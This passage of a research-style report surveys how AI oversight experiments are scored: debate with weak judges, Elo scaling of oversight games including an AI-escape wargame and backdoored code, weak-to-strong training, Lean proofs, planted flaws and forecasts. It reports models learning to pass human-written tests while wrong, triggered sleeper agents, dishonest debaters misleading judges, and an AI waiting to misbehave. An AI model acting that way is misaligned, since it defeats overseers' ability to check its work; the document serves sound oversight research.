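In the same data, the share of matches that a judge accepts estimates its false positive rate, because every match is certainly wrong and the matches are a random sample of the model's wrong answers. This requires many questions, since 300 "no" answers at a 5% match rate yield only 15 matches.

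Estimating accuracy from ruled-out options also takes more data than estimating it from gold labels. Yin and colleagues calculate that the same precision requires 1 + (K − 2) ÷ A times as many ruled-out options as gold labels, where K is the number of answer options and A is the model's accuracy. That is 3.4 times as many for a model with 85% accuracy and four options, and 71 times as many for one with 20% accuracy and 16 options.

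In practice, the researcher would use both kinds of answer. With 400 patients, about 100 specialists would say yes and 300 would say no. If the model's accuracy is 85%, the standard error is 3.6 percentage points from the "yes" answers alone and 3.8 from the "no" answers alone. Averaging the two estimates, with slightly more weight on the more precise one, reduces the standard error to 2.6 points.

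The calculation depends on drawing the ruled-out option at random and on specialists knowing their own field. The following invented figures show what happens to a model whose true error rate is 15% when one of these conditions fails:

| How specialists rule options out | Match rate | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| At random, with no mistakes | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| Always the most tempting wrong option, which the model picks in 70% of its mistakes | 10.5% | 31.5% |
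| Always the easiest one to dismiss, which it picks in 5% of its mistakes | 0.75% | 2.3% |
| At random, but specialists miss 10% of the cases in their own field | 7.6% | 22.7% |

The last row shows how much a modest rate of human error matters. When a cardiologist wrongly rules out a heart condition, a model that gave the correct diagnosis counts as certainly wrong, and the formula multiplies that mistake by three. The researcher can partly check for this, because with four options a quarter of the specialists should say yes. If noticeably fewer do, some are missing cases.

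Yin and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers, using a program to pick wrong options at random instead of having specialists rule them out. A small OpenAI model scored 59.5% on GPQA with the full key. Estimates from 120 ruled-out options averaged 59.2% over three runs, with a standard error of about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the same number of gold labels. The estimate was much worse on a small set of financial reports from 16 industries, averaging 10.8% compared with 19.4% from gold labels. Its standard error there was about 16 points. The team also used the estimates to score agents in an automated search for better AI agents. The resulting agents beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks, so even this weak signal can guide development.

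These results confirm the arithmetic. They can't show how reliably real specialists rule things out, which is the more doubtful part.

The method also reaches less far beyond human knowledge than it appears to. If each specialist can reliably say yes or no about one option, asking all four gives the full answer, so people collectively know it even though no one person does. On a superhuman task, the specialist responsible for the right option couldn't confirm it and would have to say "I don't know". Specialists would presumably say the same about tempting wrong options and rule out only the obviously bad ones. The third row of the table shows this case, in which the model looks far more accurate than it is.

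### Letting people use AI to write the key

If people can't write a good key on their own, they might be able to write one with an AI assistant. *Confirmation Bias* describes two relevant experiments, although neither was designed to produce a key.

In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They gave a first answer alone and then questioned a GPT-3.5 model for as long as they liked, typically spending seven minutes per question. The model's answers were right on three of each person's four questions. Talking to it raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying its answers.

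Each of the 192 people had one question on which the model was wrong, and 72 of them (38%) ended up with the right answer to it. For overall accuracy to be 71%, the group must also have rejected about 18% of the model's correct answers. Some of the corrections were lucky, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model had happened to argue for the right answer during the conversation.

Because seven minutes is short, the second experiment gave 106 freelancers about 20 minutes to research each of 48 questions on the web. They first saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and the answer was right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. The freelancers scored 73% with the list and 74% without it. Research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. The same happened with a later group who earned $15 for every correct answer. People apparently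 found support for some of the model's claims and took it as support for the conclusion.

Ten other people researched the same questions with no AI help and also averaged 73%. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. The researchers recruited these ten separately, and ten people are too few to prove that GPT-4's help did harm, but there is no sign that the help made anyone's answers more accurate.

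Even when aided and unaided people are equally accurate, their answers don't make equally good keys. Suppose a team wants to compare the assistant from the first experiment with a rival model that is right 90% of the time. One key comes from people whom the assistant helped and who deferred to it at the rates found in that experiment. The other comes from people who had no help and are right just as often, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's. The rival's mistakes are unrelated to those in either key.

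| | True accuracy | Score against the aided key (71% right) | Score against the unaided key (71% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant | 75% | 77% | 61% |
| The rival | 90% | 67% | 67% |

The unaided key is poor and shrinks a 15-point difference between the models to about six points, but it ranks the better model first. The aided key ranks the worse model first because the people who wrote it adopted many of the assistant's mistakes. When a system helps write the key that will test it, the key resembles the system's answers more closely as the system becomes more persuasive, and a completely persuasive system would score 100% whatever its accuracy.

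Collecting more votes doesn't solve this if every voter has talked to the same assistant. Using a different assistant helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the system under test, and models often choose the same wrong answers.

Researchers can limit the damage by recording each person's answer before and after the help, so others can see how much the assistant changed people's answers. They can also let the assistant look up passages without showing its opinion. Showing the case for both answers may also help. In the first experiment, people who read arguments for both sides were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. Overall they scored 73%, against 69% for the others, but the experiment didn't establish a general benefit.

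All these people were non-specialists working alone with models from 2023. A panel of experts might better resist an assistant's persuasion, but today's assistants are also more convincing. The experiments give no reason to expect a person helped by a strong model to check that model reliably.

### A weak model in the judge's seat

Using a weaker overseer avoids the circularity, because the key can come from people who finished their work long before the experiment. A weak model acts as the judge and a stronger one as the expert, and neither has to be better than the people who wrote the key. Model judges also cost little to run, so researchers can run thousands of trials and vary the gap in ability between the two models.

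Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, did this at Google DeepMind with 128 questions from each of nine tasks. They describe their design as sandwiching with fixed labels in place of the expert group. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued the cases, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones. These models are now old, so the results are useful mainly for what they show about the design. In some tasks, as in the QuALITY debates, the judge couldn't see a text that the debaters could. In others, such as mathematics and logic, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was less able.

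Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant defends a wrong answer half the time. The team therefore also had the judges answer without help. When the judge couldn't see the text, debate was better than no help for all but the weakest judge, but giving the judge the text was better still. When nothing was hidden from the judge, the benefit of debate mostly disappeared. On the text-only tasks of this kind, GPT-3.5 judged somewhat better with debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference, and the weakest judge did worse. Much of debate's earlier success with QuALITY therefore seems to come from passing information to the judge, so it is weak evidence that debate helps a judge who has all the information but can't understand it.

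Kenton and colleagues also let the expert choose which answer to defend. As the expert, Gemini Pro 1.5 chose correctly on 84% of the text questions where nothing was hidden from the judges. Judges were much more likely to reject its wrong choices when a second debater argued against it than when it argued alone, but they were also somewhat more likely to reject its correct ones.

A method can produce a high accuracy score just because the expert is usually right. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with OpenTrust, a method in which the judge believes whatever the model says. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer to school mathematics problems more than 90% of the time, so a judge who trusted it blindly would also score above 90% and beat most oversight methods without providing any oversight.

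They propose measuring how much better a model does by arguing for the truth. In one run, the model argues for the correct answer, and the judge gives that answer a probability p₁. In another, it argues for a wrong answer, which the judge gives a probability p₂. The "agent score difference" compares the two:

agent score difference = log p₁ − log p₂

If a judge believes the honest argument with probability 0.8 and the dishonest one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of those probabilities is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero and the method gets no credit.

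The team tried this on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and three stronger models as the experts, some of which had a calculator. For these results, they used a version of the score that works out as twice the plain difference between p₁ and p₂. Converted back to that plain difference, the results were:

| Method | Average p₁ − p₂ |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.62 |
| One argument for one side | 0.61 |
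| Consultancy, where the judge asks questions | 0.14 to 0.18 |
| Debate | 0.68 to 0.71 |

Debate ranked first, but its lead over a judge with no help was fairly small. The judge did much worse when it questioned a consultant than when it didn't hear from one, apparently because the conversation gave the consultant more chances to mislead it. The ranking is only suggestive because it is based on 100 questions and one judge model.

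The new score removes the false credit for trust, but it relies on the answer key even more than accuracy does, because researchers must know the correct answer before they can tell a model to argue for or against it. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that a method might do well only in areas where the truth is available.

### How oversight changes as the gap widens

Because researchers can choose both models, they can also measure how quickly oversight deteriorates as the gap grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger opponent who tries to defeat it. They rate both with the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings gives the chance of winning:

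overseer's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

Equal players each win half the time, and an overseer rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven.

These ratings apply to one game and one role. To relate them to general ability, the team used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' replies. They describe the game rating as flat below some level of general ability, where a model can't play the game at all. Above that level, the rating rises in a straight line, then levels off when better play is no longer possible.

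The team also studied a chain of overseers. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Each step is easier than one big leap, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the last model is 400 points more able than the first overseer, and the game favours the overseer by 300 points when both sides are equally able. If ratings in the game rise one for one with general ability, the chances are:

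| Steps | Overseer's chance at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 64% | 41% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |

Two steps are best here, and the chain still fails more often than it succeeds. Engels and colleagues made the same kind of calculation for four games, using slopes measured on real models and a gap of 400 points:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Effect of greater general ability | Success of the best chain |
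|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters barely change | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy among six players | Both improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | Both improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Overseers improve, the AI barely changes | 9.4% |

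The rates fall further when the overseen system is stronger. Only debate uses an answer key from untimed human readers. In Mafia and Backdoor Code, the researchers know the truth because they set up the games, and in Wargames a third model decides whether the AI escaped.

The most encouraging result is that, in debate, judges' accuracy stayed flat as the debaters got stronger, which suggests that stronger debaters don't get better at fooling a given judge. *Confirmation Bias* raises a serious objection. The questions stayed equally hard while the judges improved, so better judges may have known more of the answers. In that case, the rise in accuracy with stronger judges would reflect their knowledge instead of their skill at judging arguments. To separate the two, a researcher would have to make the questions harder as the judge gets stronger, and check that the judge can't answer them alone.

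Elasky and colleagues did record how well each judge could solve the tasks alone, and their results don't follow the size of the gap in any simple way. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, and scored judges by macro-F1, an average of how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. The last column shows how much adding a critic improved this score over consultancy:

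| Stronger model and judge | Task | Stronger model solves | Judge solves | Gain in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0 points, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points (could be chance) |
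| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |

The first two pairs have almost the same gap, but only one of them benefited. The pair with the largest gap gained 14 points. The two conditions mentioned earlier, a critic who beats the judge and a judge who checks the critic's claims, predicted the outcome better than the gap did. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed for the gpt-oss pair, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

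A second consultant didn't produce the same gain in the programming tests, so the benefit didn't come from more computation alone. Longer debates didn't help either. In the pairs that benefited, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Most of the benefit seems to come from one independent check, provided that the checker is good.

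A single curve of oversight success against general ability can therefore mislead, because two overseers with the same ability gap from a system may differ greatly in how they use help. Five pairs on two kinds of task are too few to show how often that happens.

### Performance gap recovered

Researchers also use weak models to train strong ones and then ask how much of the strong model's ability the weak labels brought out. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new questions. They trained a larger model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they trained the same larger model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. They summarised the result as the performance gap recovered:

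performance gap recovered = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 72% when trained on weak labels and 84% when trained on correct ones, the strong model has recovered 12 of the 24 points between them, or half the gap. Recovering none of the gap means that it scored the same as its supervisor. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. With an improved training method, GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5. It recovered much less of the gap when they trained it to predict which chatbot replies people prefer.

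The researcher needs the answer key twice to compute the denominator, first to train the strong model on correct labels and find its ceiling, and then to score both models. She can't do either on a superhuman task.

She can still count how often the strong model disagrees with its supervisor, but the count alone doesn't show which of them is right more often. Suppose they disagree on 28 of 100 two-option questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. If the strong model is right on 20 of these, its score rises from the supervisor's 60% to 72%. If it is right on only 8, its score falls to 48%. With a ceiling of 84%, the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that it recovers is 50% in the first case and −50% in the second.

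The recovered share tolerates some errors in the key. If there are two options and the wrong labels are unrelated to the models' mistakes, the errors shrink the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the share doesn't change. It is less reliable if the errors follow a pattern. The model that sets the ceiling is trained on the key, so it may learn the key's mistakes and be marked correct for repeating them. The ceiling would then be too high and the recovered share too low.

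### From weak models to human overseers

Researchers test how well a weak model such as GPT-3.5 oversees a stronger one such as Gemini because they hope a person facing a superhuman system will be in much the same position. This assumes, among other things, that weak models and people make similar mistakes.

There is a little direct evidence for it. In the first experiment in *Confirmation Bias*, people who saw arguments for both sides got better at catching the model's mistakes, without a clear gain in overall accuracy. The weak judges in the DeepMind study behaved similarly but, unlike the people, also became worse at accepting the model's correct answers. Kenton and colleagues' judges also often favoured an answer because of its position, and may have preferred arguments from their own family of models. People have different weaknesses, such as fatigue or reluctance to contradict an expert,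 and a strong system could learn to exploit those instead.

Extrapolation also assumes that a trend measured among weaker models continues above human level. A researcher using the Elo curves would need to place human overseers on the scale of general ability, which is hard because people are better than current models at some things and much worse at others. She would also need to know that the straight part of the curve stays straight at higher ability. If debaters' persuasiveness stays flat up to today's models and then starts to rise, experiments on today's models won't show the rise.

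Most of these experiments also use models that mislead only because a prompt tells them to, so the earlier doubt about such models applies here too. Developers have usually trained these models to be honest, which may make them poor liars and the judge's task too easy.

Burns and colleagues point out two further ways their set-up differs from human supervision of future superhuman models. Large models learn from text in which people have already done many of the tasks well, so weak labels may only bring out abilities the models learned from human examples. A superhuman task would have no such examples. Future models may also be very good at predicting human mistakes, and might therefore copy a human supervisor's errors more closely than GPT-4 copied those of a much smaller model.

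Researchers could test the first of these assumptions now by giving the same questions, arguments and methods to weak models and to timed human judges, and scoring both against the same key. If the methods ranked in the same order with several kinds of weak model as with people, there would be more reason to trust experiments that use weak models in place of people. Establishing this would take many human judgments, and the result would cover only questions that people can already answer.

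## Letting tests, proofs, planted flaws or later events settle the answer

Specialists and weak judges both depend on people who know the answers, but some questions can be settled without anyone knowing the answer beforehand. A computer can run a program and print the result, or check a proof line by line. An experimenter can put a mistake into a correct solution and so know exactly where it is. Next month's inflation figure will show whether a forecast was right, however persuasive a judge found it.

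### Running the program

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an attempt at New York University to build a debate experiment in which judges who couldn't program had to decide which of two outputs a function gives for a particular input. The researchers took functions and test cases from HumanEval and APPS, two collections of programming problems, and had GPT-4 invent a plausible wrong output for each test case. The judges saw the function, the input and both outputs, then followed a debate or questioned a consultant. They could also search the web.

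The team chose code because a non-programmer can see a whole function and still not follow it, whereas the judges in the debates about stories lacked only information. The answer key comes from running the function, so it doesn't depend on any human being able to trace the steps.

Five judges, who had all worked on Khan and colleagues' debates, completed two pilots:

| Questions | Model arguing | Correct in debate | Correct in consultancy |
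|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | GPT-4 Turbo | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| APPS, much harder | Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Ten judgments per cell are too few to rank the two methods. The team was worried that judges did so well in consultancy, because an experiment on protecting people from a misleading expert needs an expert who can mislead them, and these models couldn't. For example, GPT-4 Turbo had to argue, wrongly, that a function that counts sentences beginning with the word "I" returns 1 for "Hello world". It appealed to the function's "abstract logic".

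Claude 3 Opus refused to argue if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the correct side. The researchers gave it a doctored record of the program's steps to make its false arguments more concrete, but this didn't help much. Harder questions reduced the refusals, but the models defending correct answers made many more mistakes. The team dropped the project in that form, and the postmortem treats the pilots as a failed setup, not as evidence against debate.

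The answer key may have been wrong about the function behind both debate verdicts scored as wrong in the HumanEval pilot. The function appears meant to convert 8 into base 3, and the options were 22 and 222. A correct conversion gives 22, but the function printed in the postmortem subtracts the base where it should divide, so it returns 222. If the recorded output came from a correct version of the function, both judges were right.

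Running a program shows only what that version did with that input, so the result can't serve as a gold label if the judge was looking at a different version. This kind of error in the answer key is easy to find, though, because anyone can run the code that the judges saw.

### Why passing tests is weaker than being correct

The NYU judges had to predict a single run. An overseer more often wants to know whether a program works on every possible input, and usually no number of runs can show that. Researchers therefore use a set of tests, each pairing an input with the output it should produce. People write the tests, so the answer key is only as thorough as its writers were. The APPS problems that Wen and colleagues used have 34 tests each on average, and a program that passes all of them counts as correct.

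If a program gives the wrong output for 1% of inputs and the testers choose inputs at random, it will pass all 34 tests with probability 0.99³⁴, or 71%. Good testers instead catch many accidental mistakes by trying awkward cases, such as an empty list or a very large number.

That helps less against a model that has learned what people test. As described earlier, Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests. When evaluators wrote three to five tests of their own, the trained model's wrong programs could pass them all, while wrong programs from before training typically failed the first. The model had never seen these tests, so it had apparently learned which kinds of input people tend to try.

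People's verdicts also correlated more strongly with those two simple tests (0.59) than with correctness, as measured by the full set (0.49). The correlation between two people's verdicts on the same program was 0.63, only slightly higher than the correlation with the two tests.

An experimenter can look for such failures by keeping a separate set of tests, written by different people, out of training. If a trusted but slow program already solves the problem, she can compare its outputs with those of the program being tested on thousands of random inputs. These checks catch programs that pass when they should fail, but somebody has to read the task to discover that a test expects the wrong thing, as some did in the coding benchmarks that OpenAI audited.

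### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the author writes both the statement and its proof formally, and a program checks that every step follows. The person running the program doesn't need to understand why the proof works.

In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results with Lean proofs. In the company blog post *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), noze admits that on the results themselves "we have no standing to say anything", but still discusses how the proofs guarantee them. An overseer who can't follow the mathematics is in the same position. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, but Quartz (2026) reported that these ten proofs contained no such gaps.

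On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a much larger and more uneven collection of 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI announced Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and promised more. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version.

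The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. A complete Lean proof can't contain such an error in its reasoning, because the checker would reject the step. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting claims.

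Expert readers have to judge the manuscripts that have no Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found only one with formal verification, so coverage in one field can be far below 42%.

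#### What the checker leaves to people

Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement matches what the mathematicians meant. For example, nobody has proved Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose somebody writes it in Lean with a faulty definition that counts every odd number as prime. The proof then takes one line, because any even number is 1 plus another odd number. Lean would accept this proof, even though it doesn't prove the actual conjecture.

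A suspiciously short proof can reveal a mistake in the formal statement, as can testing a definition on an easy case, such as whether 9 is prime. Two people can also write the statement separately and use the proof checker to confirm that their versions are equivalent. They might both misunderstand the problem in the same way, but a Lean proof still greatly reduces what people have to verify, because reading a short statement is much easier than checking a long proof.

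A correct formal statement can still mislead someone who hasn't read it closely. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and carries a million-dollar prize. The official problem can be solved by proving any one of several statements. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that OpenAI claims to have proved those labelled C and D, and that this claim is narrower than the announcement. The result is that a fluid initially at rest can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down. But a fluid at rest stays at rest unless something pushes it, so the result must involve an outside force. Someone who saw only the headline might think it covered a fluid with no outside force acting on it.

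A valid Lean proof shows that a claim is right, but the lack of one doesn't show that the claim is wrong, because perhaps nobody has formalised it yet. To measure the false positive rate in an oversight experiment, the experimenter also needs claims that are certainly wrong, each with a counterexample or a formal proof of its negation. The three withdrawn manuscripts contain bad arguments, but their conclusions might still be true. Many of the questions that matter in supervising AI, such as whether a research plan is sensible, have no formal statement to prove.

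### Planting the mistake

An experimenter who needs wrong answers can make them by taking a solution she has good reason to think correct and changing a step so that it no longer works. She then knows that the solution is flawed and where, so she can check whether a judge who rejected it found the real problem.

OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) compared models that review code with human contractors on programs containing inserted bugs. The models caught many more of these bugs, even though the contractors spent a median of 50 minutes per task. The contractors sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, and the researchers said the group didn't represent the best that people could do. But the inserted bugs served as the answer key, so the key didn't depend on how good the contractors were. If the researchers had scored the models against the contractors'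 reviews, they would have counted many real bugs as false alarms.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, built five datasets of correct and flawed solutions in medicine, science, mathematics, law, programming and Lojban. Some of the flaws are mistakes that models made naturally, while in other cases a person or model wrote a flawed solution on purpose. The researchers asked models to classify each solution as correct or flawed and then to name the error. These are the best scores that any model achieved on part of the collection:

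| Material | Source of the flaws | Telling correct from flawed (F1) | Naming the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Models' own mistakes | 0.94 | 80% |
| GPQA science questions | Experts wrote flawed solutions | 0.80 | 69% |
| Mathematics and science theorems | A model wrote flawed solutions | 0.87 | 87% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | Models wrote arguments for and against | 0.97 | 77% |

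F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of correct solutions the model recognises with how often it is right when it calls a solution correct. F1 scores can't be compared directly with the percentages, but comparing models still shows a gap between the two abilities. On the GPQA questions, GPT-4o was about as good as two newer models at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at naming the errors.

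The gap matters most when an argument reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. Recchia and colleagues selected arguments that correctly said whether a program worked but gave a faulty reason, such as misdescribing the bug. The best model identified the flaw in 40% of these arguments, and a human expert identified it in 26%. Scoring only the verdicts would have counted all of these arguments as successes.

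Planting a flaw can also make the answer key wrong. The change may be harmless, or the original solution may already contain a mistake, and a judge who correctly reports that mistake will lose points. Mixing in unaltered solutions can expose such mistakes. If several judges object to the same step of a supposedly correct solution, an expert should check it again.

Even people who know about a flaw can disagree about where it begins. Recchia and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model both the correct and the flawed version of each solution and asked it to describe the first error. Its answers matched those of the solutions' authors 79% of the time on the science questions and 91% on the theorems. Some of the disagreements were probably o3's mistakes, but a judge who sees only the flawed version is unlikely to match the authors every time.

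### Whether planted flaws behave like natural ones

Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that introducing flaws is somewhat artificial, and that a deceptive model might make different ones. They also found signs, in the arguments about programs, that a flaw is easier to spot if it leads to a wrong conclusion. An experimenter who plants only errors that change the final answer may therefore make the judge's task too easy.

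This can badly distort an estimate of how many mistakes remain. Suppose a team plants 50 errors in a large program, and the reviewers find 40 of them, or 80%, along with 20 natural errors. If natural errors are just as easy to find, then

estimated natural errors = natural errors found ÷ share of planted errors found = 20 ÷ 0.8 = 25

and only about 5 remain. But if the reviewers catch just 40% of natural errors, there were 50 to begin with and 30 remain. The planted errors alone can't tell the team which estimate is right.

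Wen and colleagues tested whether success carries over from planted flaws to a planted model. They used a "sleeper agent", a language model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appeared in its instructions. MacDiarmid and colleagues then built a detector that reads the model's internal activity. They recorded this activity for two short texts, one in which an AI confirms that it is helpful and one in which it denies this. The difference between the recordings gave them a direction to look for while the model was writing programs.

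The detector scored 99.3% AUROC on the sleeper agent. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad program a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gets 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%. Wen and colleagues strengthened the detector with a small neural network and tried many settings. It still worked well on the sleeper agent, but even the best setting did little better than guessing on their own model, whose errors had arisen in ordinary RLHF.

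A plausible reason is that the sleeper agent switches into a different mode when its trigger appears, which leaves a clear trace inside the model. A model that writes an incorrect program because it can't write a correct one doesn't switch modes, so its internal activity may look much the same whether the program is right or wrong.

The result covers one kind of detector and one small model, so other detectors may transfer better from planted behaviour to natural errors. Still, it shows that a nearly perfect score on planted behaviour can be useless for predicting how well a detector finds natural errors. A researcher who wants to rely on planted flaws should collect some natural ones on the same kind of task, have experts confirm them, and compare detection rates. *FindTheFlaws* contains both kinds, but mostly in different subjects, so its scores can't separate the effect of planting from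 that of the subject.

### Waiting for the outcome

Forecasts need no planted flaws, because later events show which answers were right and which were wrong. The experimenter asks a question about the future, writes down exactly what will count as yes or no, records the judge's answer, and waits for the outcome. She doesn't need to be better at forecasting than the judge or the AI system.

The outcome of a single event is weak evidence of whether the forecast was reasonable. If a judge gives 80% to something that doesn't happen, the judge may have been overconfident or unlucky. Of 64 independent events forecast at 80%, about 51 should happen, but chance alone can move the success rate by about 10 percentage points in either direction. Forecasts that all depend on the same thing, such as the state of the economy, provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts.

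Waiting for events is also impractical during training, when a developer may need verdicts on thousands of outputs a day and can't use an answer that arrives in two years. The researcher can ask about next week instead, but then she has to assume that success with short forecasts carries over to long ones. She can also use events that have already happened but are too recent to be in the model's training data, as Bowkis and colleagues suggest doing with finished research projects. The model must then be unable to look up the result.

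Even after the event, a question's wording can make its answer hard to settle. An experimenter can easily check whether OpenAI withdrew any of its 722 manuscripts within a week, but would find it much harder to establish whether outside mathematicians found the first serious error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit discovered the problems, while Infobae reports that experts detected the error before the withdrawal. The experimenter could mark the same forecast on the second question right or wrong depending on which report they read.

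Sometimes the judge's decision prevents the outcome that would have shown whether it was right. Suppose an AI system proposes 100 experiments and claims that each will work. A judge accepts 60, and the laboratory runs only those, of which 45 work and 15 fail. Nobody learns whether the other 40 would have worked. The false positive rate, which is the share of bad proposals that the judge accepted, could therefore be anywhere from 27% (15 of 55) if all 40 would have failed to 100% (15 of 15) if all 40 would have worked.

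The laboratory can narrow down the false positive rate by running 10 of the 40 rejected experiments, chosen at random. If 7 fail, about 28 of the 40 would have failed, and the false positive rate is roughly 15 ÷ 43, or 35%. This requires running ten experiments that the judge advised against, which is acceptable for cheap chemistry but not for deploying a model that the judge considers dangerous.

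Later events can settle only questions about things people can observe. A trial can show whether a drug lowered blood pressure, but not directly whether the explanation for the effect was right. Similarly, a year without an incident doesn't distinguish a safe AI system from one that is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave.

### When judges can check only a few statements

An overseer without a complete answer key may still be able to verify parts of an argument, for example by running one test or checking one lemma. In a small experiment with AI judges, however, giving the judges a few reliable facts made their judgments worse.

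Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-long descriptions of three fictional continents and 106 questions about them, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, which could both see the description, debated each question three times. The judge was either a third copy or a much smaller model with 8 billion parameters. The judge couldn't see the description, but it could submit a few statements to a separate "oracle" model that could. The oracle was supposed to answer "yes" if the text supported a statement, "no" if the text contradicted it, and "not addressed" otherwise.

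The table shows how often the dishonest debater won. Each figure is based on 318 debates, except the one for 20 checks, which is based on 39:

| Statements the judge could check | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

With two checks, each judge was wrong 7.5 percentage points more often than with none. For the larger judge, that is a fivefold increase and unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence of an increase is weaker for the smaller judge.

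Checking sometimes turned the larger judge's correct verdict into a wrong one. In about 60% of these cases, the oracle had answered "no" to something true, or roughly true, that the honest debater had said. In one debate, the judge asked whether a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The description mentioned the payment but not a dispute, so the oracle should have answered "not addressed". Instead it answered "no", and the judge took this as evidence against the honest side. A better oracle would avoid many of these mistakes.

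The smaller judge made about 80% of its errors in another way. It checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, got a "yes", and concluded that this debater had the better argument.

That inference is weak because dishonest debaters also say many true things. Suppose the oracle confirms 90% of the honest debater's statements and 80% of the dishonest debater's. A judge who starts at 50% should be only 53% confident that a debater is honest after one confirmed statement, since 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.53. A judge who jumps to 80% would do better not to check. People make the same mistake when they verify one quotation and then trust the whole argument, as the timed judge in the invented story did after finding the line about the battery.

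The experiment has the same weakness that ended the code debates. The larger judge was right 98% of the time without access to the description, so the dishonest debaters were evidently not very convincing, and checking the description could hardly improve the judge's accuracy. Claude could decide the facts of its own fictional worlds, but some answers in the key are still debatable, such as whether a blockade strengthened a country's economic position overall.

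The larger judge made no mistakes when it could check 20 statements, although 39 debates are too few to distinguish an error rate of zero from one of about 5%. The harm may therefore come from checking too few statements or the wrong ones. But a judge with 20 answers about a one-page text has learned much of the text's content and hardly needs the debate.

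## Estimating accuracy from consistency and agreement alone

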